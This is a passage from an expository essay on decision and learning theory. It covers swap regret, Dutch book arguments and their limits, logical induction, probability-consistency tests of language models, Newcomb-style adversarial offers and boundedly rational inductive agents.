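If the learner's average swap regret tends to zero, the optimiser cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. Over the rounds where the learner played Right, the optimiser played some mixture of Top and Bottom. With no swap regret, Right must be nearly a best reply to that mixture. The optimiser could have committed to the same mixture in a single round, so its average over these rounds can be no higher than the Stackelberg value. The same applies to the learner's other actions.

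Known methods can convert any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. Foster and Hart's guarantee implies that a player who makes the best immediate reply to calibrated forecasts also has no swap regret.

Limiting ordinary regret is enough to protect the learner when it has only two actions, or when the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, as when two people bet against each other. The Bayesian bookmaker lacked this protection because its method did not limit its regret in payouts.

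A learner that always defects against tit-for-tat has zero swap regret, because defecting was the best reply to every move it faced. It still earns about 2 points less per round than it would have by cooperating. Swap regret doesn't count this loss because, like ordinary regret, it treats the opponent's moves as fixed.

The best plan against a learner can be hard to compute. Deng and colleagues treat the optimiser's task as steering the state of a mean-based learner, which is described by its totals for each action, but they left open how to compute the best way to do this. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) both report that the problem is computationally hard. This gives learners limited protection, because a simple two-stage plan like the one above can be very profitable without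 being the best. The gains are smaller in some games. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) includes a matching-pennies example where one form of surplus grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so that surplus per round shrinks towards zero.

### Agents that also predict themselves

A learner that models its opponent as a fixed stream of moves will miss these effects. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes an idealised agent that predicts its own actions along with everything it observes. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, any other agents and how they all learn. The agent updates these hypotheses by Bayes' rule and uses its forecasts to plan.

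As a result, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose it plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself and thinks the copy will make the same choice with probability r. It expects 3r points if it cooperates and r + 5(1 − r) if it defects, so it cooperates when r is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. With tit-for-tat, the learner's move causes the opponent's next one, but the two copies choose at the same time and neither affects the other. Critics of evidential decision theory, as this reasoning is known, therefore say that each copy should defect.

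Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its forecasts converge to the truth, even when the other agents are learning and changing. They also prove that such agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", where each agent's strategy is a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to the other agents' actions.

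The first part of the theory assumes that the true universe is among the hypotheses. The second part meets this condition with reflective oracles and a Solomonoff-style prior that covers all computable universes. This prior gives more weight to universes that contain similar agents, because a shorter program can describe them. The construction solves the problem of mutual prediction in principle, but it is uncomputable because the oracle is.

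The convergence theorem does not guarantee cooperation or a high payoff. The equilibrium is subjective, so an agent may be wrong about the results of actions it never takes. Suppose two identical agents each believe the other will defect whatever they themselves do. Both defect, see the defection they predicted, and never find out what would have happened if they had cooperated. This outcome appears to satisfy the definition of a subjective embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues also define an objective version based on the true similarities between agents, but they prove convergence only to the subjective one.

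## What Dutch book arguments do and do not test

Each of the two identical agents who defect has consistent beliefs that match everything it observes, yet both would have done better if they had both cooperated. Philosophers usually test whether an agent's beliefs are consistent by asking if somebody could use its own betting odds to make it lose money whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees such a loss is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey outlined the argument in a 1926 essay, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s.

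### The theorem and its converse

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to an event A and 0.6 to not-A, and will buy or sell a contract that pays $1 on either outcome for 60 cents. A bookie sells the agent both contracts for a total of $1.20. Exactly one pays out, so the agent gets $1 and loses 20 cents. If the agent gave 0.4 to each, the bookie would buy both contracts from it for 80 cents and collect $1.

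The Dutch book theorem covers every case of this kind. If an agent's prices break any of the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. The axioms are:

- No probability is below 0.
- Anything that must be true has probability 1.
- If two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a Dutch book against an agent that violates any of the probability axioms. An agent that violates a consequence of the axioms can also be guaranteed to lose money. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.5 to rain but only 0.4 to "rain or snow". A bookie sells the agent a 50-cent contract that pays $1 if it rains, and buys from the agent a 40-cent contract that pays $1 if it rains or snows. These trades leave the agent down 10 cents.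 Whenever the first contract pays the agent a dollar, the agent owes a dollar on the second, so it loses at least 10 cents overall.

This is a reason to obey the axioms only if obeying them protects the agent from a guaranteed loss. Hájek compares an argument without that protection to warning people that they will die if they break a rule, when those who keep it will die too. In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny each proved the converse theorem: if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. If we take the prices as the true probabilities, every bet at those prices has an average gain of zero, and so does any finite set of them. If the agent lost in every case, the average would be negative. Prices that obey the axioms are called coherent.

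### Coherent prices that lose 40 cents a bet

Suppose a type of event happens 90 per cent of the time, and a learner prices a contract that pays $1 if the event happens at 50 cents, and a contract on its opposite at 50 cents too. These prices are coherent, so no Dutch book exists. But somebody who knows the frequency can buy a contract from the learner on every event. The learner collects 50 cents and pays out an average of 90 cents, so it loses an average of 40 cents a bet. After 100 independent bets, it has typically lost $40, and its chance of being ahead is less than one in a trillion trillion. This still isn't a Dutch book, because the events might all fail to happen.

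Coherence doesn't require the learner to notice its mistake either. If it were certain from the start that these events were independent tosses of a fair coin, it would keep its price at 0.5 forever and remain coherent.

A second learner gives 0.9 to each event and 0.11 to its opposite. These prices add up to 1.01, so a bookie can take one cent from it for certain on each event. The person who knows the frequency can't take more than that, because the learner's price for the event is exactly right and its price for the opposite is only a cent too high. The incoherent learner therefore loses 1 cent where the coherent one loses 40. Hájek likewise points out that a sure loss of a penny is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

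### Taking either side against a bookie who knows no more

The theorem is about sets of numbers and needs no assumptions about people. Concluding that an incoherent agent is irrational requires further assumptions, including some about how the agent and the bookie behave.

In a Dutch book argument, the agent has to accept either side of a bet at its stated odds, while the bookie chooses the side and the stake. An agent can escape every Dutch book by refusing to bet. It can also quote separate prices for buying and selling. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to both A and not-A, but pays at most 45 cents for either contract and demands at least 75 cents to sell one. The bookie can't profit from this incoherence, because it would collect at most 90 cents for selling the agent both contracts and would have to pay out a dollar.

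People who present the argument also usually assume that the bookie knows the agent's prices but knows no more than the agent about the events. Hájek points out that the theorem doesn't depend on this. A bookie who knows every result can take the agent's money, but his bets would have lost if the results had been different, so they are not a Dutch book. The assumption does affect how to interpret the agent's losses. If a bookie with no extra knowledge is certain to win, the agent's prices must be at fault. A bookie with extra knowledge also beats coherent agents, so his winnings don't show whether the agent is consistent.

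An agent betting against people who may know more than it does has reason to quote two prices, as a market maker does. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris, 1997) shows how private information makes a person's betting odds differ from their beliefs. In its example, two people consider a bet on whether a Republican will win a presidential election. Each sees a private number between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher if the Republican is going to win. They know each other's prior probabilities, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept.

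Suppose the first person's prior is 0.75, the second's is 0.25, and the bet is at even odds. If the first person sees the number 0.4, her probability falls to 0.67, which still seems to favour betting on the Republican. But, like Ann in Milgrom and Stokey's example, she has to consider what the other person's acceptance would tell her. He accepts only if his own number is at most one half, so his acceptance would lower her probability to 0.40, and she should refuse. If their prior odds differ by a factor of four or less, they never bet.

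Her bets no longer measure her beliefs, because she is also responding to what the other person might know. Her refusal therefore does not mean that her probability was below one half.

### Why de Finetti moved from bets to scores

De Finetti originally used bets to measure people's probabilities, but later preferred a version of the Brier score, which needs no bookie. Berkovitz writes in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti switched because he thought betting against a bookie was a game in which the agent may have a reason to announce probabilities that differ from its real ones.

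De Finetti described a closely related problem in a passage that Morris places at the head of his paper. De Finetti calls it a shortcoming of the betting method that the people on the other side may "have better information" or even know the outcome, and adds that this would lead to game theory. According to Berkovitz, he also worried that people don't value money in proportion to its amount, and that they may not care enough about a bet for it to reveal what they think. Strategic play was therefore a reason for the change, but not his only objection to bets.

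When forecasts are scored rather than used for betting, the test that replaces the sure loss is whether other forecasts would score better whatever happens. An agent that forecasts 0.6 for both A and not-A gets a total Brier score of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not A happens. Forecasting 0.5 for both would give 0.50 either way, a lower and therefore better score. De Finetti showed that such an alternative exists for every incoherent set of forecasts and for no coherent set. *Proper scoring rules, dominated forecasts, and coherence* gives conditions under which other strictly proper scores can replace the Brier score in this argument.

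Using a Brier score instead of a bookie still tests only coherence. A learner that assigns a probability of 0.5 to events that happen 90 per cent of the time still passes, because any other forecast would score worse on one of the two outcomes. The learner scores 0.25 on every event, whereas a forecast of 0.9 would average 0.09, and lower scores are better.

### Why an avoidable bet should matter

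Few people meet a bookie who knows all their probabilities. Hájek argues that the bare possibility of meeting one is no reason to change one's beliefs, just as the possibility of a painful death in Venice is no reason to avoid the city. Even a serious threat would show only that incoherence has bad consequences. Hájek takes an example from Christensen's *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991), in which a police force tortures everyone who violates the laws of probability. The victims would have a practical reason to obey, but the torture would not show that their beliefs had been mistaken.

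The argument also has a mirror image, which Hájek calls the Czech book. A generous customer could buy both 0.6 contracts from the agent for $1.20 and get back $1, giving the agent a certain gain of 20 cents. If a possible sure loss counts against incoherence, a possible sure gain seems to count in its favour. Hájek's solution, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent with 0.5 on each side can then also gain 20 cents for certain by buying both contracts at 40 cents each. Both coherent and incoherent agents can therefore make sure gains, but only incoherent ones can suffer sure losses.

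Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, defends a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone losing money. He suggests that a degree of belief of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet at 2 to 1, even if the person has good reasons not to take it. A set of odds that guarantees a loss is defective, which anyone can discover by reasoning alone. If a single set of beliefs sanctions all those odds, the beliefs are defective too. Christensen does not claim this is a proof. He also rejects Ramsey's view that the fault lies in the agent's preferences, because an agent with no preferences would still be wrong to think P more likely than "P or Q".

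*Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* replies to the same objections with a hypothetical second agent that has the same probabilities as the first but cares only about the money from its current bets. When somebody offers this agent the Dutch book, it accepts a certain loss even though it wants money, so the paper concludes that the fault must lie in its beliefs.

Both replies assume that an agent that thinks each bet is fair should also think the whole set is fair. Hájek calls this the package principle and gives cases where it fails. A person who needs the exact bus fare may value two small prizes much more together than separately. The second agent avoids that problem if it values every dollar equally, but placing one bet can also change the chance of winning another. Hájek imagines betting that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics,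 so placing the first bet makes him less likely to win the second.

### Bets before and after new evidence

A Dutch book can also catch an agent that changes its mind in the wrong way. The usual rule for changing probabilities is conditionalisation, which *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) writes as

new probability of H = old probability of H given E,

where E is the evidence. Christensen illustrates the cost of breaking this rule with a department dinner. He gives a 0.5 chance that the restaurant will be Thong Thai, and a 0.9 chance that he will enjoy the meal if it is. But he plans to lower that chance to 0.8 if he learns that they are going there. A bookie who knows this offers three bets, each of which Christensen considers fair when he accepts it.

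| Bet | Thong Thai, good meal | Thong Thai, bad meal | Another restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before he knows the restaurant | +$10 | −$90 | $0 |
| 2, before he knows the restaurant | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| 3, if he learns it is Thong Thai | −$20 | +$80 | no bet |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

The first and third bets have the same effect as buying a $100 contract on a good meal for $90 and selling it back for $80. The second bet spreads the loss so that he also loses if they eat elsewhere.

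This "Dutch strategy" needs stronger assumptions than an ordinary Dutch book. The bookie has to know in advance how Christensen will change his mind. It must also be certain that Christensen will find out whether they are going to Thong Thai before he learns anything else.

Christensen questions whether the bookie needs to wait. Someone who already thinks 0.8 is the reasonable response to the news should accept a version of the third bet now, provided it is called off if they eat elsewhere. The three bets then form an ordinary Dutch book, which exposes a conflict between beliefs that the person holds at one time. A mere tendency to react in a certain way doesn't create this conflict. For example, hearing that a friend is trying to quit smoking might make Christensen sure that the friend will succeed, even though Christensen doesn't now think that would be a reasonable response.

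The distinction matters because similar bets can exploit anyone who distrusts their own future beliefs. Taken at face value, these bets would support Reflection, the principle that people should endorse in advance whatever they will later believe, even if they are about to take a drug that affects their judgement. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* counts a set of bets as showing incoherence only if it would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. By this standard, the argument for the probability axioms works and the one for Reflection fails, but whether the argument for conditionalisation works remains open.

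### Consistent learners with the wrong model

A learner can conditionalise perfectly and still use a misspecified model, one that leaves out the truth. Suppose an event has a 0.5 chance, and a test for it gives the correct result 60 per cent of the time. The correct probability is 0.6 after a positive result and 0.4 after a negative one. A learner who believes the test is right 80 per cent of the time overreacts, moving to 0.8 or 0.2, while one who believes it is right 55 per cent of the time underreacts, moving to 0.55 or 0.45. Both are coherent and update by Bayes' rule within their own models, so neither is open to a Dutch book, even one that combines bets placed before and after the test result.

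But suppose the bookie knows how reliable the test is and sees each result before offering a bet.

| Learner | Bookie's trade after a positive result | Bookie's trade after a negative result | Learner's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreacts | sells at 80 cents a contract worth 60 | buys at 20 cents a contract worth 40 | 20 cents |
| Underreacts | buys at 55 cents a contract worth 60 | sells at 45 cents a contract worth 40 | 5 cents |

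These average losses are the same whether or not the event happens, so the bookie needs to know about the test but doesn't need an opinion about the event. We can call such a set of bets an expected Dutch book, because it guarantees a loss on average in every state of the world, but not a loss every time.

A learner is safe from expected Dutch books only if it updates using the true reliability of the evidence. If its price is wrong after any result that can occur, a bookie who sees that result can profit on average by trading with it. The bookie can also use bets at the learner's starting prices to spread that profit evenly across the states. Conditionalising on a wrong model therefore protects the learner from sure losses but not from expected Dutch books.

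*The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) seems to contradict this, finding that a hostile opponent can make an overreacting agent's expected loss arbitrarily large but can't exploit an underreacting agent at all. The results differ because the opponent in this paper doesn't see the agent's evidence, so it has to offer a menu of bets and let the agent choose.

In the test example, the bookie exploits the overreacting learner by offering to sell contracts at 79 cents and buy them at 21. The learner buys after a positive result and sells after a negative one, losing an average of 19 cents per contract. If it trades 10,000 contracts each time, it loses an average of $1,900 each time.

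The bookie wants to buy contracts from the underreacting learner at 56 cents after a positive result, when they are worth 60. But the learner can sell at the same price after a negative result, when they are worth only 40. The learner loses 4 cents per contract on average in the first case and gains 16 in the second.

No other menu gives the bookie an average profit from this learner. After a positive result, each contract is worth 5 cents more than the learner thinks, and after a negative result, 5 cents less. Given the same menu, the learner never chooses to hold more contracts after a negative result than after a positive one. Its errors therefore can't cost it money on average, and it never accepts a bet that it expects to lose money on. A learner that overreacts makes the opposite errors, so it holds the most contracts when it overvalues them most.

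Underreaction is therefore safe only if the learner's evidence is private. A bookie who reads the same news can offer different bets after each story and make money from both learners.

### A test for learners that can't prove everything

Coherence is also too strict in one respect. Mathematical theorems must be true, so a coherent agent has to give probability 1 to all of them, including those nobody has proved. If an agent prices an unproved theorem at 0.5, a Dutch book against the agent exists, even if no bookie can find it. Hájek notes that the Dutch book argument uses a standard of rationality meant for agents who know every logical truth.

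Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a test for more limited learners in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day, the learner sets prices for contracts on mathematical statements, while a separate process gradually proves or disproves them. Traders are programs that buy and sell at the learner's prices. They must be efficient, meaning their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

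A trader exploits the learner if its losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. Both are assessed over every outcome that the proofs so far have not ruled out. The learner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

A single set of prices is coherent if it isn't open to a sure loss. The logical induction criterion also requires the learner to pick up patterns over time. For example, suppose the learner prices a series of statements that certain very distant digits of π are not 7. If efficient programs can find no pattern in these digits, about 90 per cent of the statements should be true. If the learner keeps pricing them at 0.5, a trader could start with a dollar and repeatedly spend a fifth of its money on the contracts, waiting for proofs to settle each round of bets. The trader can't lose more than a dollar, but its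 wealth will grow without limit. To meet the criterion, the learner has to move its prices towards 0.9. The criterion therefore rules out a mistake much like the one that cost the coherent learner 40 cents a bet.

Garrabrant and colleagues also describe an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day, it gives every trader on a growing list a limited budget and combines their orders. It then looks for prices at which the combined order can gain no more than a tiny amount. Suppose there is one contract, and the combined order buys at low prices and sells at high ones. If the order changes gradually with the price, it neither buys nor sells at some price in between. There could be no such price if a trader bought at every price below 0.5 and sold at every other price, so the theory requires orders to change without jumps.

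The daily gains are small enough that their total stays below a fixed limit. The budgets also limit how much the traders can lose. If one trader's gains grew without limit, the others' losses couldn't cancel them out, and the combined gains would exceed the fixed limit. Therefore, no trader on the list can exploit the learner, and the list eventually includes every efficient trader.

The learner's prices become coherent in the limit, but the criterion guarantees nothing at any finite time. Suppose a learner meets the criterion, and we replace its first million days of prices with 0.6 for every statement and 0.6 for its negation. Traders can make a lot of money during those days, but only a finite amount, so the changed learner still meets the criterion. Therefore, no finite record of prices can show whether a learner meets it, and meeting it doesn't protect a learner from losing one large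 bet tomorrow. The guarantee also doesn't cover traders who use more computing power than the definition allows.

### Dutch book tests of language models

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of three language models. They asked the models for probabilities of related political, economic, technological and social events. Ten scenarios tested whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to 1. Another ten tested whether the models ever gave an event a higher probability than a broader event that included it, and a final ten tested whether they gave two descriptions of the same event the same probability.

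When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, violations fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Qwen 2.5 32B also improved markedly. Filbry and colleagues suggest that seeing its earlier answers is enough for a model to keep its later ones consistent. A bookie could therefore prevent a model from doing this by opening a new chat for each question.

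The violation rates don't show how much a bookie could win, because even a gap of one percentage point makes a Dutch book possible. The rates are also rough, because each rule was tested on only ten scenarios. Two of the three models were more than a year old by October 2026.

Filbry and colleagues tested updating separately by asking models to identify a hidden animal or protein from the results of questions or experiments. With reasoning switched off, each of the five models tested eventually gave the right answer a probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program's. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program on the simpler version of the protein task.

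## Bets that depend on a prediction of the bettor

A Dutch book works on any events, including ones that neither side can influence. An opponent can also win by predicting which bet the agent will take and then setting what each bet is worth. To price such a bet, the agent has to forecast its own choice, and philosophers disagree about how it should use that forecast.

The standard example of a bet that depends on a prediction of the bettor is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

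- **Causal decision theory** values an option by what choosing it would bring about. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more either way, and the theory recommends it.
- **Evidential decision theory** values an option by what the person should expect after learning that they had chosen it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, that is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so the theory recommends taking one.

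Evidential theorists usually end up with more money in Newcomb's problem, but causal theorists reply that they took the most they could get given what was already in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, therefore looked for a case where a causal theorist could walk away without a loss but chooses an option that loses money.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

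In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and the buyer cannot choose at random.

The box the buyer takes holds money only if the seller predicted the choice wrongly. Buying therefore loses an average of 25 cents (0.25 × $3 − $1). Evidential decision theory uses this calculation and recommends buying nothing.

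Causal decision theory uses the buyer's beliefs about the boxes before the choice, because choosing cannot change what is in them. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Then

chance of money in box 1 = p₀ + p₂, and chance of money in box 2 = p₀ + p₁.

The two chances add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is one half or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 and costs $1, so the theory recommends buying a box whatever the buyer believes about the prediction.

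These beliefs can even be calibrated. Suppose the buyer plays 1,000 times and takes each box 500 times, and the seller always predicts the other box when she is wrong. Each box then holds money in 500 of the 1,000 rounds, which matches the beliefs of a buyer who gives each box a 50 per cent chance of holding money. But the box the buyer takes holds money in only 250 rounds, so the buyer spends $1,000 and gets back $750. This resembles adverse selection, except that the buyer's own choice selects the bad bets.

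The seller does not need to be very accurate. If each box costs $1 and she predicts correctly with probability ½ + e, she can profit by filling one box with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e). At 55 per cent accuracy, $2.10 is enough. One box then looks worth at least $1.05 to the buyer, but the box the buyer takes is worth 94.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

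In a second version, the buyer's loss is certain rather than average. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A causal theorist at that point treats his choice on Tuesday as an event to forecast, expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents, and pays the fee. Refusing both offers would have cost him nothing. This works even if the seller knows no more than the buyer, since somebody else could make the prediction and fill the boxes without telling the seller what is in them.

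### Can a causal theorist avoid the loss?

A buyer can defend against the seller by choosing a box with a coin toss that the seller cannot foresee. The buyer then finds money at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average. This is good practical advice, but causal decision theory doesn't require it, because under the theory the toss is never better than the better of the two boxes. The seller can also remove the money if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing then causes the boxes to be empty, so the theory rules it out, and the original argument for buying a box applies again. A buyer that is a deterministic program cannot use this defence against anyone who can run a copy of it.

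Another response is to recommend only choices that still look best once the buyer knows what they will do. Philosophers call these choices ratifiable. In the table below, the seller's errors are split evenly between the two other predictions, and a box looks worth buying if its chance of holding money is above one third.

| What the buyer knows | Chance of money in box 1 | Chance of money in box 2 | Best option by causal reasoning |
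|---|---|---|---|
| "I will take box 1" | 0.25 | 0.875 | Box 2 |
| "I will take box 2" | 0.875 | 0.25 | Box 1 |
| "I will take neither" | 0.875 | 0.875 | Either box |

In every row, the recommended choice differs from the one the buyer has just predicted. The buyer therefore can't decide what to choose by accurately forecasting their own choice, because following the resulting recommendation would make the forecast false.

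The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends causal decision theory, accepts this. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he says that an option should be best according to the beliefs held at the moment of choice, not those held earlier. Taking either box or neither would then be irrational, and the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that not buying is intuitively better in that case, but he could also understand someone who said that rationality doesn't determine what to do.

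This reply removes the recommendation to lose money. It doesn't help a program that must return an answer and whose opponent can predict it, because in that case the theory either gives no recommendation or relies on an intuition from outside the theory.

Causal theorists might also defend the change of mind between Monday and Tuesday by comparing it to Newcomb's problem. There, they would pay to commit themselves to one box before the predictor examines them but take both boxes afterwards, because the examination ends their influence over the money. Evidential theorists are similarly inconsistent if both boxes are transparent, since they would pay in advance to commit to one box but take both after seeing the money. In the Adversarial Offer, however, the prediction is already complete on Sunday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify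 a different view of the same boxes.

A causal theorist could instead follow whatever plan would have looked best at the start. Planning to refuse everything beats planning to pay 20 cents, so this policy avoids the Monday fee. It doesn't help with the single offer, where there is no earlier decision, so the buyer still loses 25 cents on average. It also makes choices depend on trivial details. Someone who had to decide whether to eat a peppermint before the predictor examined them would take one box in Newcomb's problem, but someone without that earlier decision might take both.

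The most successful repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider gives the buyer several sets of probabilities instead of one. In one set box 1 is probably empty, and in another box 2 is. A buyer who judges each option by its worst case declines both boxes, yet still takes both in Newcomb's problem, where the extra $1,000 is available in every case. However, the repair can also make the buyer too cautious when nobody has predicted anything. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and the buyer may pay $1 for a ticket that pays $3 on heads or for one that pays $3 on tails. In the worst case each ticket is worth 75 cents, so the buyer refuses both, even though a fair coin would give an average profit of 50 cents.

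### An option that is only good if nobody takes it

The conflict does not depend on causal decision theory. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, reduce the offer to two options:

- The safe option pays ½.
- The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a deterministic agent knows what both options are worth and always chooses the better one. The risky option is worth 1 if the agent chooses the safe option and 0 if it chooses the risky one, so the agent chooses the worse option either way, and no such agent can exist. The argument has the same form as the construction of a bit sequence that defeats any given computable predictor.

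A sensible agent takes the safe option and earns ½ every round. It can correctly forecast that the risky option is worth 1 in each of those rounds, but it can never collect that 1, because taking the risky option would change the option's value.

An agent might avoid the problem by forecasting what it will earn if it takes each option. Logical inductors seem well suited to this because they learn to forecast the results of long computations, including facts about their own prices. But Garrabrant and colleagues list the lack of a method for making decisions among the drawbacks of their algorithm, and *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why one is hard to add.

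Suppose an agent can choose 5 or 10, and its reward is its choice divided by 10. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its reward given each choice, and takes the option with the higher estimate. It should choose 10, but Garrabrant shows that it may choose 5 forever.

An agent that relies on an inductor's estimates can earn half of what it could, even when every forecast that can be checked is accurate. This can happen if one trader starts with most of the money in the market that produces the estimates. The trader uses conditional bets, which are void if their condition is not met, to hold the estimated reward at 0.5 if the agent chooses 5 and at about 0 if it chooses 10. The agent therefore chooses 5. The first estimate is correct, and the second is never tested because the bets on it are void. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

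In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat noted that an agent could solve this example by proving what each choice leads to. The difficulty remains when the agent has to learn the consequences from experience. Another commenter suggested giving money to traders who bet on every action, so that the market never treats any action as nearly impossible. Eisenstat replied that the misleading trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the action, so it isn't enough for traders to think that it might.

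An obvious remedy is to make the agent take each option occasionally, say 1 per cent of the time. It then discovers that 10 pays more and chooses it in nearly all the remaining rounds. But some actions are disastrous even if taken only once. Garrabrant considers it a more serious drawback that an action taken as an experiment may be harder to predict than the same action taken on purpose.

In his example, the agent gets a small reward for choosing 10 and a much larger one for being someone whom the inductor expects to choose 5:

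reward = (choice + 100 × the inductor's probability of 5) / 1,000.

The inductor has no information about when the agent will experiment, so it assigns the same probability whichever option an experiment selects. In the experiments, choosing 10 therefore always gives 0.005 more reward than choosing 5. The agent learns to choose 10, the inductor learns to predict this, and the reward settles at about 0.011. An agent that chose 5 in 99 rounds out of 100 would get a reward of about 0.104.

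Garrabrant's second obstacle arises when the agent knows too much. Suppose a fair coin determines a bit that the agent can see but a powerful predictor can't. The agent always earns its choice divided by 1,000. If the bit is 1, it also earns up to 0.1 if the predictor expects that it would have chosen 5 after a 0. The best plan is to choose 10 after a 1 and 5 after a 0, which earns 0.0575 on average. But once the agent sees a 0, choosing 10 earns 0.005 more than choosing 5, so it chooses 10. The predictor foresees this, so the agent earns only 0.01 whatever the bit is.

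Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret, which is easier for people who behave the same way whether or not they have one. A Bayesian agent could choose its whole plan using the probabilities it had before seeing the bit. Garrabrant could not find an equivalent for logical inductors, whose beliefs about computations do not come from a fixed prior that they could return to.

### Promises that the agent has to test

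Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer avoid asking what reward an untaken option would have given. Their agent faces a series of decisions. In each round, it chooses one option, announces an estimate of the reward it is about to receive, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent has a list of hypotheses, programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward in every round.

A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) has to satisfy two conditions:

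- **It does not overestimate.** In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **It has grounds for every rejection.** The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by taking its recommended options, and those tests must have gone badly.

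To judge the tests, Oesterheld and colleagues define a hypothesis's record as

record = the sum of (reward − promise) over the rounds in which the agent tested it.

The record must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. A few disappointing tests therefore do not justify rejecting the hypothesis forever.

In the game with the safe and risky options, one hypothesis always recommends the safe option and predicts a reward of ½. The safe option always pays exactly that, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least ½. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must be at least ½ too. The risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent has to take the safe one in nearly every round, and it can do this without working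 out what the risky option would have paid.

The conditions also deal with the choice between 5 and 10. A hypothesis that recommends 10 and promises a reward of 1 is always right, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The misleading trader succeeded because its pessimism about 10 prevented anyone from testing that choice. A pessimistic hypothesis can't prevent testing here, because the agent has to test any hypothesis that promises a higher reward.

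### An auction for control of the agent

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the agent's option, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time.

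We can prove that this agent does not overestimate by tracking the money in the accounts, which equals the total allowances plus the total rewards minus the total winning bids. No account goes below zero, so the total of the estimates can exceed the total rewards by at most the total allowances. With the formula above, that limit is about 16 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 per round.

The agent also has reasons for rejecting hypotheses. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid, it must have been unable to afford to bid the full amount it promised, so its balance is below 1. Its total allowance grows without limit, so it must have lost nearly all of that money in tests, the rounds where it won the auction and the reward fell short.

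Suppose only two hypotheses compete in the game with the safe and risky options. The first recommends the safe option and promises ½, while the second recommends the risky one and promises 1. The second can win only after saving more than half a point. With the allowances above, it wins in rounds 5, 34, 249 and 1,837, each time getting nothing and losing its savings. The agent takes the safe option in the other 9,996 of the first 10,000 rounds.

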